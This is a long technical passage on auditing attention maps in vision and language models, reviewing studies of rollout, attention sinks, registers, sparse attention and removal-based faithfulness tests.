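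So if the hard captioner selects a middle cell, it hasn't necessarily excluded any part of the image. The calculation gives an upper limit on which pixels can influence the cell. Pixels near the edge of the cell's receptive field reach it through far fewer connections than pixels at the centre, so they usually have less influence, but only an experiment can show how much less.

In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) distinguish late masking, which hides regions after the network has computed its features, from early masking, which hides them in the input. They trained classifiers to recognise 200 bird species, then tested them on birds in front of misleading backgrounds.

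| Source of the mask | Where it acts | Accuracy, usual backgrounds | Accuracy, misleading backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised segmentation | Input | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| Supervised segmentation | Late features | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned by the model | Input | 90.1% | 86.1% |
| Learned by the model | Late features | 89.1% | 76.0% |

The two supervised masks would look alike as overlays, with the bird bright and the rest dark. But on misleading backgrounds, late masking lowered accuracy by 14 points, presumably because the features at the bird's location already contained information from the background.

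The learned early mask comes from a model called iFAM. Its selector looks at the whole image and marks patches as foreground or background. Its predictor, a second network, then sets all attention to and from the background patches to zero in every layer. When Aniraj and colleagues made these masks soft, accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds fell only from 86.1% to 85.7%. On a task with cats and dogs, accuracy on the hardest group fell from 88.6% to 86.3% with soft masks and to 75.5% without the second network. Removing the second network changes more than where the mask acts, so the larger drop can't be attributed to the mask's position alone. Even so, the results suggest that an auditor should check where the mask acts before checking whether it is soft or hard.

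### Glimpses, location policies and word features

Models that crop raw pixels avoid the receptive-field problem, but information can still get past the map by other paths. For the Recurrent Attention Model, the inventory should list the glimpse's coordinates and any wide, low-resolution patches in the glimpse.

It should also record what input the location policy has received. The policy of Mnih and colleagues depends only on earlier glimpses, but the selector in iFAM receives the whole image. Although the background pixels don't reach iFAM's predictor, they can affect which patches it receives, and that choice may carry information.

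In text models, the features for one word can also contain information about other words. Suppose a recurrent encoder reads "the film was not good" from left to right. It reads "not" before "good", so its features for "good" can represent "not good". An encoder that also reads from right to left can put information from the whole sentence into every word's features. A map with all its weight on "good" would show the weights correctly, but a reader might conclude that the model had ignored the negation.

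### How transformers mix positions

A transformer does this kind of mixing in every layer. It splits its input into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or image patches, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Each layer compares a token's *query* with every available token's *key* to produce attention weights. It then uses these weights to average the tokens' *values* and adds the result to the token's own numbers, a step called a residual connection. After one layer, the position that held "good" may contain part of "not", and the next layer's weights apply to these mixtures.

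In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how quickly this makes raw weights misleading. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. They then blanked out each word in turn, ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the correct answer, and compared that ranking with the ranking by attention. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences, where 1 is perfect agreement.

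| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention agreed well with blanking out in the first layer, where each position still holds mostly information about its own word, but poorly from the second layer on.

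*Attention rollout* is a method for tracing attention weights back to the original tokens. It averages each layer's heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights, into a single matrix W. To account for the residual connection, it replaces W with A = 0.5W + 0.5I, where I is the identity matrix, so that half of each token's new content comes from the token itself. It then multiplies the A matrices from all the layers together.

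Suppose a model has two layers and three tokens: "not", "good" and a summary token from which it makes its prediction. In layer 1, "good" attends to "not" with weight 0.8 and to itself with weight 0.2, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the summary token attends to "good" with weight 0.9 and to "not" with weight 0.1, so the raw map of the last layer shows the prediction depending almost entirely on "good". After the residual correction, layer 1 makes "good" a mixture of 0.4 "not" and 0.6 "good", and layer 2 makes the summary token a mixture of 0.5 itself, 0.05 "not" and 0.45 "good". Rollout therefore assigns the two words almost equal importance, with 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.23 for "not" and 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 for "good".

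This calculation assumes that information mixes in proportion to the attention weights. It leaves out the size and content of the values, the differences between heads, and the other computations in each layer. *Attention flow* drops the strict proportions and treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe, then calculates how much information could flow from each word to the output. It reached high correlations at an earlier layer, but the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so it is impractical for long inputs.

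Both methods did much worse on a pretrained model for classifying the sentiment of sentences. Abnar and Zuidema compared attention with gradients in that model, and the last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They also warn that rollout is biased toward early tokens in decoders, the type of transformer behind most current language models, unless the auditor corrects for it. Each token in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so early tokens have more routes to the output.

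### Attention sinks and registers

*Attention sinks* are tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little of their own content. One cause is that softmax weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant to a head, the weight has to go somewhere. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in the translation model NLLB-200, the marker at the end of the source sentence receives about 83% of the attention and the content words about 12%. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes how the usual sink in decoders is the first token, while in vision transformers it is often a patch of plain background.

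For maps over images, the most direct evidence comes from Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They studied ten vision-language models, which feed image patches and text into the same language model. Seven had strong sinks among the image patches, and four of those use full attention in every layer. In these four, at the layer where sinks were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output, because their value vectors are small.

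Zhang and colleagues then edited the sinks' keys so that they no longer attracted attention. In the same four models, accuracy changed by at most three points, and the freed attention went to a text token that was already a sink. But the brightest patch in the map, which had never been on the object the question asked about, was now on it in 16% to 72% of images, although the object had gained no attention.

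InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but use different language models, and sinks received 2% of the image attention in one model and 24% in the other. A map's bright spots can therefore depend more on the language model than on the picture. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a single text token received 57% of the question's attention on average over the layers examined. A map drawn over the image alone omits that attention and rescales the rest.

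An auditor can't simply delete the sinks, because researchers disagree about what they do. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) sets out two readings. A sink may be an empty position that a head uses when no token is relevant, or it may be a place where the model stores information to retrieve later. Results from the four models above support the first reading. So does *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026), which tried to recover a text's topic from individual positions in three language models. At the positions that received the most attention, accuracy was no better than chance.

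The second reading has good evidence too. In the Gemma-4 models, Zhang and colleagues found that the image sinks carry values of normal size and that removing them changes the output. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reported something similar in DINOv2, a vision transformer. About 2% of its patches, mostly in plain background areas, had unusually large feature values and appeared as bright spots on attention maps. A simple classifier could recover a patch's position in the image from its features 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches and 22.8% for these outliers. When identifying a car model from one patch's features, it was right 10.8% of the time with an ordinary patch and 85.2% with an outlier. The network had discarded what was in the outlier patches and used the space to store information about the whole image. So the information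 stored at a bright spot on the sky may matter a great deal to the output, even if the sky itself is irrelevant.

Darcet and colleagues solved the problem by adding *registers*, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. Networks trained with them no longer produced the outliers, and their attention maps became smoother. On one benchmark, a method that finds objects from DINOv2's features improved from 35.3% to 55.4%, though it got slightly worse with another network, OpenCLIP. The drawback for an audit is that registers can collect information from every patch and pass it to the token that represents the whole image, but a map of the patches doesn't include them. The map looks cleaner partly because information that used to pass through patches now passes through registers.

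Gates have a similar effect. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) describes earlier work in which learned gates on the attention output cut the first token's share of attention from 47% to under 5%, and notes that Qwen3-Next uses such gates. An auditor needs the gate values as well as the attention weights, as with the gate in the 2015 captioner.

### Why top-k attention doesn't exclude the other tokens

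Several current language models select tokens before attending to them, which looks like hard attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced a design in which a small network called an indexer scores all the preceding tokens, and the main attention then reads only the 2,048 with the highest scores. The GLM-5 models use the same mechanism, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026). In a context of 128K tokens, each query reads one token in 64, but the other 98% may still have affected the output.

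That conclusion is wrong for two reasons. First, every layer makes its own selection for every query token, as *IndexCache* (2026) explains, so a token that one layer leaves out can enter through another. Second, the selected tokens contain information from other tokens. Each of the 2,048 selected tokens may have attended to 2,048 tokens in the layer below, and 64 selections that don't overlap would cover the whole context. Two layers can therefore, in principle, connect the output to every token.

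*Multi-layer Indexer* reports that adjacent layers select strongly overlapping sets of tokens, so if one layer omits a token, the next layer is likely to omit it too. This makes information less likely to get past the map by the first route, but it doesn't undo any mixing that has already happened in lower layers.

DeepSeek trains the indexer to match the distribution of the main attention weights, without using the error in the model's text predictions. Selecting a token therefore means only that the indexer predicts it will receive attention, not that the token matters to the output.

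Vision transformers that discard patches to save computation need the same scrutiny. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) describes one method that merges the least-attended patches into a weighted average and another that removes background patches from attention but keeps updating them through representative tokens. In both cases, information from the dropped patches stays in the network. Even if a model deletes patches completely, the remaining patches may have absorbed information from them in earlier layers. iFAM's masks avoid this by applying the same exclusion in every layer.

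### Saccader and the rule for selections

Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019), in *Saccader*, designed an image classifier in which selecting a region really does limit what the classifier receives. It has three parts:

1. A *representation network* computes features and class scores for patches of the image. It replaces most of the usual 3-by-3 convolutions with 1-by-1 convolutions, which read no neighbours, so the receptive field stops growing at 77 by 77 pixels. On a 224-pixel image, this gives 361 possible locations, 8 pixels apart, each covering about 12% of the image.
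2. An *attention network* takes the features from all the locations and combines them over wider areas.
3. The *Saccader cell* uses the result to choose one location after another, and keeps a record of its choices so that it doesn't return to the same place.

The prediction is the average of the class scores at the chosen locations. It uses no starting state or other summary of the image, so an auditor can see exactly how much each patch contributed to each class's score.

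Elsayed and colleagues trained the model in three stages. They first trained the representation network on all locations together. They then taught the location policy to visit locations in order of their highest class score, and finally trained the whole model with REINFORCE on six glimpses. The second stage gives the policy a reasonable starting point, which helps with the noisy rewards of hard attention.

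The most accurate version uses Saccader only to choose locations. It crops patches at those locations from a sharper, 331-pixel version of the image and passes them to a separate, more powerful classifier. With six glimpses, it reached 75.03% accuracy on ImageNet while the classifier processed 29.47% of the image. Six non-overlapping patches would cover about 70%, so the glimpses overlap heavily. The best conventional networks of the time were still more accurate.

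The 29.47% figure applies to the classifier, not to the whole system, because the location policy processes the entire image at lower resolution. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the choice of patches hard to interpret. When they blacked out the chosen patches, accuracy fell more than when they blacked out patches chosen in other ways. But they measured this on a different, standard network, so the result shows that the patches are useful for classification in general and gives little evidence of how Saccader itself classifies images.

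An auditor can check whether an inventory of paths is complete by holding the selection fixed, replacing everything outside it with noise and running the predictor again. If the output changes by more than rounding error, the inventory has missed a path. Saccader, iFAM and the version of the Recurrent Attention Model that reads single 8-by-8 patches should pass. The hard captioner should fail because of its starting state and its wide receptive fields.

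Only selection on the raw input, with no other path to the predictor, guarantees that unselected content did not reach the predictor directly.

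## Testing a soft attention map against the model's behaviour

Soft attention passes every part of its input to the next stage. Reading the code can therefore show an auditor how information might get past the map, but finding out whether the bright regions drove a particular output takes experiments on the model. Most of the standard experiments come from a 2019 dispute about text classifiers with three parts: an encoder that turns each word into a list of numbers, a soft attention layer that averages those lists, and a final layer that predicts a class from the average. The encoder was usually a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. These models are dated, but most have a single attention map, so it is relatively easy to see what each test establishes about it.

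### Does the model need its attention weights?

An auditor who can retrain the model should first check whether learning the attention weights improves its performance. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) trained each classifier twice, once normally and once with all the attention weights fixed at the same value, which turns the attention layer into a plain average. They compared the two versions on F1, a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

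| Dataset | Task | Learned weights | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | Does a hospital discharge summary record diabetes? | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | Is a patient's anaemia chronic or acute? | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | Is a single sentence positive? | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | Is an article world or business news? | 0.964 | 0.960 |
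| 20 Newsgroups | Is a post about baseball or hockey? | 0.942 | 0.934 |

The plain average did almost as well on both news datasets, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those datasets from the rest of their study, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept SST as a borderline case. Passing this test is weak evidence for any particular map, because it shows only that the weights help on average.

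The next test varies the random seed, which sets a model's initial parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their seeds and compared their attention maps on the same texts. They measured the differences with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two maps are identical and about 0.69 when they give weight to none of the same words. The maps varied little on SST, but on Diabetes the maps for patients without the diagnosis varied widely from one seed to another. Each of those maps could still be faithful to the model that produced it, but an auditor's conclusions about one trained model wouldn't carry over to the next version. The variation between seeds is also a baseline for judging alternative maps, since a difference no larger than that is unremarkable.

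### Comparing the map with other rankings

The next test needs only the trained model. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by two other measures. The gradient measure is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how much the output changes when the word is removed.

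They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite order. A value of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Ranges in the table cover the two classes.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, each word encoded separately |
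| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The worst classification result is on 20 Newsgroups, where the model barely depends on its attention weights. But the maps also do poorly outside the news datasets, with gradient correlations below 0.5 on the other four classification tasks in the table. Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute much else in the paper but found this part convincing.

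It's less clear what a low correlation proves. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are the ground truth. Leave-one-out, like comprehensiveness, can miss a cue when other text supports the same output. τ also adds noise, because it counts the order of hundreds of irrelevant words as well as the few that matter. Jain and Wallace doubt that this noise explains the result, because gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, even though the same irrelevant words were included in that comparison.

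The last column of the table is probably the most informative. When the encoder processed each word separately, attention agreed with gradients fairly well. Poor agreement seems to come mostly from encoders that mix words together before attention weights them, so an auditor should expect a low score from any model with such an encoder.

### Would fewer bright words help?

One proposed remedy is to replace softmax with sparsemax, which forces most of the weights to zero. For scores of 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, softmax gives weights of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and exactly 0. The result looks more like a hard selection and is easier to read.

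In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) ran the correlation test on sparse models for three text classification tasks. They measured the importance of both the original words and the encoded versions that the attention layer averages. With a BiLSTM on IMDb, switching to sparsemax raised the correlation between attention and the gradient-based importance of the encoded words from 0.77 to 0.98. The correlation with the importance of the original words fell from 0.36 to 0.31, and in a small transformer it fell from 0.67 to 0.44.

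The sparse map was an excellent guide to which encoded words mattered, but a slightly worse guide than before to which words in the review mattered. Meister and colleagues couldn't trace the few encoded words with high attention weights back to a small set of influential words in the review. Influence stayed spread over much of the text, whether they measured it with gradients or by deleting words.

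The evidence that sparsity makes attention a worse guide to which inputs mattered is more mixed. With a BiLSTM on SST, the correlation between attention and the gradient-based importance of the words rose from 0.25 to 0.45 with sparser attention. Meister and colleagues also claim that influence spreads over more words as the weights become sparser, but the correlations they report, between −0.41 and −0.94, have the wrong sign to support this. The safer conclusion is that sparse weights don't by themselves identify the inputs that mattered.

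The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes newer methods that make attention sparse inside transformers by penalising the number of active attention connections while keeping the model's performance close to the original. In a toy example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), two small transformers learned to add two-digit numbers. Both added correctly, but the ordinary one's attention was widely scattered, while the sparse one attended first to the matching digits and then, if there was a carry, to the carry.

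That is more encouraging than the text classification results, although the task is tiny and a readable pattern still has to pass the same tests as any other. According to the survey, the method requires fine-tuning a trained model. The readable maps therefore belong to the fine-tuned model, which is a problem for an audit if the deployed model is the original.

### Moving the weights

A more direct test changes the attention weights and keeps the rest of the model fixed. Jain and Wallace encoded each text as usual, randomly shuffled its attention weights among the words and recomputed the output. They did this 100 times per text and took the median change. If a heavily weighted word explains a prediction, moving its weight to other words should change the prediction, but often the prediction barely changed. The map for one negative film review highlighted "waste", and the model's predicted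 probability of a positive review was 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the original while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In the same review, they found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and left the output at 0.01. On many texts, the divergence between the old and new weights was close to its maximum of 0.69.

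Some attention maps pass these tests. When the model predicted, rightly or wrongly, that a patient was diabetic, shuffling the weights usually changed the output a lot, and it was hard to find very different weights that preserved the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words strongly indicate diabetes, so the model needs them to make this prediction.

Alternative weights are so easy to find elsewhere because many different sets of weights can produce the same output. In a yes/no classifier with a linear final layer, the output depends on the weights only through the sum Σ wᵢ sᵢ, where sᵢ is the logit that encoded word i would produce if it received all the attention. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so it has 179 weights. Keeping their total at 1 and Σ wᵢ sᵢ fixed removes two degrees of freedom, which leaves 177 independent ways to change the map without changing the output.

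The encoder can make it even easier to change the map without changing the output much. Suppose it has encoded the review's negative verdict in every word, so that "waste", "was" and "time" have scores of −6, −5 and −4 for a positive review. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a sum of −5.7 and a probability of 0.003. Putting all the weight on "was" gives −5 and a probability of 0.007, a change within the tolerance of 0.01. The map can change this much with little effect because the encoded words are nearly interchangeable. The original map is then accurate about the weights but gives an auditor little information about why the model classified the review as negative.

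### Does a second explanation refute the first?

Wiegreffe and Pinter made two objections to this experiment. One is that it detaches the weights from the parameters that compute them. The search can set any weights for each text separately, while a real attention layer has to compute the weights for every text from the same parameters. Jain and Wallace concede that their alternative weights might be unlikely under the trained attention layer.

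To meet this objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete alternative models. The training loss was the difference between the original and alternative models' predictions minus λ times the divergence between their attention weights, so a larger λ favours attention maps that differ more. The table shows the best-scoring alternatives with an average divergence above 0.4.

| Dataset | F1, original model | F1, alternative model | Divergence between maps (maximum 0.69) |
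| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 |

Alternative models therefore exist, though they are harder to find than the search over single texts suggested. How far the maps can diverge depends on the task. On IMDb, the divergence could reach 0.615 while F1 stayed at 0.905. On Diabetes, a divergence of 0.646 brought F1 down to 0.690, lower than with equal weights.

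This training may be less effective on other tasks. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the same training failed to produce clearly different maps for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This failure doesn't prove that no models with such maps exist.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the original weights were better than the alternatives in a way that accuracy didn't reveal. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately, and varied its attention weights. On IMDb, its F1 was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.905 with fixed weights from the original BiLSTM. With fixed weights from a strongly divergent alternative model, its F1 was only 0.700. The alternative weights also did much worse than the originals on SST and Diabetes,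 but were as good on Anemia (0.932 against 0.931).

This is decent evidence that the original weights aren't arbitrary, because the words they weight heavily are useful even to a model without context. It is weaker evidence that the BiLSTM relied on those words. The BiLSTM had also read the whole text before setting the weights, so the weights could encode some of the answer.

The other objection, which is correct but limited, is that a second valid explanation doesn't refute the first. For the wolf classifier with two cues, a map of the animal isn't false because a map of the snow would explain the output equally well. The objection is even stronger against the trained alternatives than Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest, because each alternative is a different model. Its map can be faithful to it while the original map is faithful to the original model.

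But the shuffling experiment changes the attention weights within a single model. If the output stays the same when the weight moves from "waste" to "was", then the output did not depend on the weight being on "waste", even if other good explanations exist. The reply therefore supports the claim that the highlighted words could have supported the output. It doesn't show that the model needed them, and it doesn't support the claim that the model used nothing else. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept part of this, and say that their results should worry anyone who expects attention to provide the one true explanation.

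All of this concerns models whose developers were not trying to mislead anyone. But Meister and colleagues note that developers can also train attention weights to hide a model's reliance on a feature.

### Removing items until the decision changes

Shuffling disturbs the whole map at once. An auditor can test whether the items with the highest attention weights matter most by removing them. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set an item's attention weight to zero, scaled up the others to sum to 1 again, and reran only the final layer. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes per dataset.

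They first compared the effect of removing only the top-weighted item with that of removing a random one. Removing the top item usually changed the output probabilities more, and when it didn't, the two items tended to have similar weights. These results favour attention. But in models that weight whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. These documents had only about 4 to 16 sentences on average, so one might expect losing the most important sentence to change the prediction more often.

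The fuller test counts how many items must be removed, from highest attention weight to lowest, before the predicted class changes. Testing every subset to find the smallest one that changes the prediction is infeasible, so Serrano and Smith compared attention with three other orderings: random order, the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight.

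Removing inputs in order of attention changed the model's decision with fewer removals than a random order, but often with more than the gradient order. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder that mixes words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention on more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as attention did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient or better, which fits the correlation results.

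Two kinds of failure can occur here, and they mean different things:

- If another ordering changes the decision with far fewer removals, the map has ranked the wrong items at the top.
- If every ordering needs a large share of the items, the evidence is spread throughout the text and no short highlight can explain the decision. This happened often in models with recurrent encoders, some of which kept their decision until almost everything had gone.

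An auditor would hope to find that the decision changes after two or three removals and that no other ordering changes it faster. Even this result applies only to the encoded words, because removing the encoded version of "not" leaves behind whatever the encoder has already copied from it into the encoded version of "good". To make a claim about the original words, the auditor has to remove them from the input and run the whole model again.

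Serrano and Smith point out that the test suits classification better than translation or free text, where almost any change to the input will change some word of the output. The drop in the original output's probability is a better measure for those tasks.

### High weights that count against the output

Softmax weights are never negative, so the map cannot show whether a bright region counted for the output, or counted against it and was outweighed by other evidence. Whether a feature counts for or against an output is called its polarity.

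In this hypothetical example, a review calls the service "good" but everything else "horrible" and "garbage", and the model classifies it as negative with a probability of 0.86. The weights and scores below are invented, and the model is again linear after the attention layer.

| Word | Weight | Score for "negative" | Weight × score | Probability of "negative" without the word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
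| good | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| horrible | 0.3 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.50 |
| garbage | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |

"Good" is the brightest word on the map, but removing it would make the model more confident that the review is negative. An auditor who reported that the model called the review negative because of the word "good" would get the direction of the word's effect wrong.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, turned this into a test. It replaces the input feature with the largest absolute weight and checks whether the model's confidence in its original prediction moves in the direction the weight implies. Raw attention is always positive, so confidence should fall. If it rises, the explanation has violated polarity. They applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets, covering text classification and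 questions about images. The violation rates below are for attention alone and for three ways of combining it with its gradient.

| Ranking | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images (VQA 2.0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

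The gradient measures how the output responds to a slight increase in one region's attention weight. In the linear example, the gradient of the logit is the word's score, so weight times gradient is the word's exact contribution to the total of 1.8, shown in the fourth column of the previous table. Multiplying by the gradient gives "good" a negative value and moves "horrible" to the top.

Liu and colleagues emphasise the sign, but in their results the size matters at least as much. Keeping only the size reduces violations slightly more than keeping only the sign, even though it leaves every value positive, as in raw attention. It must do so by ranking a different feature first, one that drives the output.

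Even in a linear model, the product can get the direction of a word's effect wrong. When a word is removed, the remaining weights grow to compensate, so the effect depends on whether the word's score is above or below the average. In the example, a word with a score of 1 would have a positive product, but removing it would still raise the total, because 1 is below the average of 1.8. The problems are more serious in deeper models, where violations generally became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers. No method avoided violations in every case. Integrated gradients, which doesn't use attention, had a violation rate of 4% on one image model and 23% on one text model.

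Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores don't reliably catch the problem. On two models that answer questions about images, raw attention had violation rates of about 40% and still did well on sufficiency. These scores average over large groups of features, so the many bright regions that support the output can hide one that doesn't. The polarity test, by contrast, examines only the top feature. But it takes few resources, and an auditor should run it before writing that a model produced an output "because of" a bright region.

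### Missing regions are unfamiliar to the model

As with sufficiency and comprehensiveness, confidence may fall in any of these removal tests simply because the altered input is strange. A strange input can also happen to raise the probability of the original class. Either way, the auditor would attribute the effect to the missing region when it came from whatever replaced it.

One precaution is to try several replacements. Liu and colleagues use three and average the results:

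1. *Deletion* takes the word out and closes the gap, which shortens the text and can leave it ungrammatical.
2. An *attention mask* keeps the item in the input but sets the attention on it to zero, so that nothing passes on from it.
3. A *placeholder* puts a special mask token in place of a word, or a list of zeros in place of an image region's features.

An average is convenient for comparing methods, but an auditor should report the results separately. If confidence falls by 0.4 with a placeholder and by 0.05 with an attention mask, the important finding is that the two results disagree, which the average of 0.225 would hide. For photographs, blurring a region or filling it with a patch from another image looks more natural than a blank square, but the patch may add new evidence.

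A random control is just as important. Removing the same number of randomly chosen regions, with the same replacement, shows how much gaps in general lower the model's score. Only the difference between this drop and the drop from removing the highly attended regions is evidence about the map. The control is imperfect for images because a hole in the sky and a hole in the middle of an animal aren't equally strange.

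Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed removing the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, training a new model on the altered images and measuring its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with gaps, a fall in accuracy means that the removed pixels held useful information. But the test no longer measures the model under audit. If the original model relied on the wolf and the new one learns to use the snow, accuracy will hold up, and the test will underrate a map that correctly highlighted the wolf. Retraining is therefore better suited to comparing explanation methods than to checking a particular map. Alternatively, a developer can train the original model on partly masked inputs from the beginning, so that later removal tests don't present it with unfamiliar inputs.

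In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) replaced all-or-nothing removal of words with partial removal. They randomly set some of the numbers that represent each word to zero, and the word's importance score determines what share. For a word with a score of 0.8, their sufficiency test keeps about 80% of the numbers and their comprehensiveness test keeps about 20%.

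Graded removal has two advantages for soft maps. It needs no cut-off between highlighted and unhighlighted words, and it distinguishes a map with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 from one with 0.55 and 0.45, which ordinary removal would treat alike if both rank the words in the same order. Zhao and Aletras report that the graded scores favoured more faithful explanations more consistently than the usual scores did. Graded removal damages the text more gently and evenly, but a word with a random fifth of its numbers missing still doesn't resemble the training data.

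### Predicting removal effects from attention

Current language models have hundreds of attention heads, so the auditor first has to decide which map to test. Averaging all the heads is common but unreliable. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) looked at how Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football match. One head attended strongly to the distances of the three field goals, while others attended to unrelated words. The average over all heads was highest on a seemingly arbitrary token.

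Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head that sets how much to rely on it. A passage's score is the sum, over all heads, of the head's coefficient times the attention the passage receives from that head. Suppose head A gives three sentences weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and head B gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A plain average ranks the third sentence highest, at 0.45. If the learned coefficients are 2 for A and 0.1 for B, the scores are 1.41, 0.41 and 0.28, and the first sentence ranks highest.

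The coefficients come from removal experiments. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times for each of 2,000 training examples, each time masking about half of the tokens, chosen at random, in every layer and recording the probability of the original response. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens followed those probabilities as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. Scoring a new response takes less than half as long as a single run.

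The scores were tested on new examples in two ways. The first test removes the five highest-scoring passages and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls. The second removes random sets of passages and computes the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. This test is more demanding because the scores must also be right for passages in the middle of the ranking.

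AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and gradients. It did about as well as fitting a separate model to many removals for each response, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did quite badly. Coefficients learned on a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned on the task itself. AT2 also worked on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, tracing final answers back to sentences in the model's written reasoning.

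This somewhat changes the conclusions from 2019. Attention weights contain a good deal of information about what a model relies on, but an auditor has to calibrate them against the model's behaviour to extract it, and a raw heat map is uncalibrated. The reliability of the calibrated scores also depends on how tokens were removed. AT2 learns from inputs with about half the tokens masked, and its tests also use masking, so any peculiar reaction of the model to masked text would affect both. High test scores would then reflect an ability to predict that reaction. An auditor who uses such a method should therefore check a sample of its predictions by changing the text in another way, such as deleting or rewriting sentences.

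Influence is also different from support, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out. A passage can influence a response without supporting it, or the reverse. Tools that present such scores as citations can make it easy to confuse the two.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to image regions. For each stretch of a model's written reasoning, it averages each head's attention from that stretch to each region. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 numbers per region. A learned estimator uses these numbers to predict how the text would change if the model could no longer attend to that region. The model already computes the attention weights as it writes, so the attributions can appear alongside the text.

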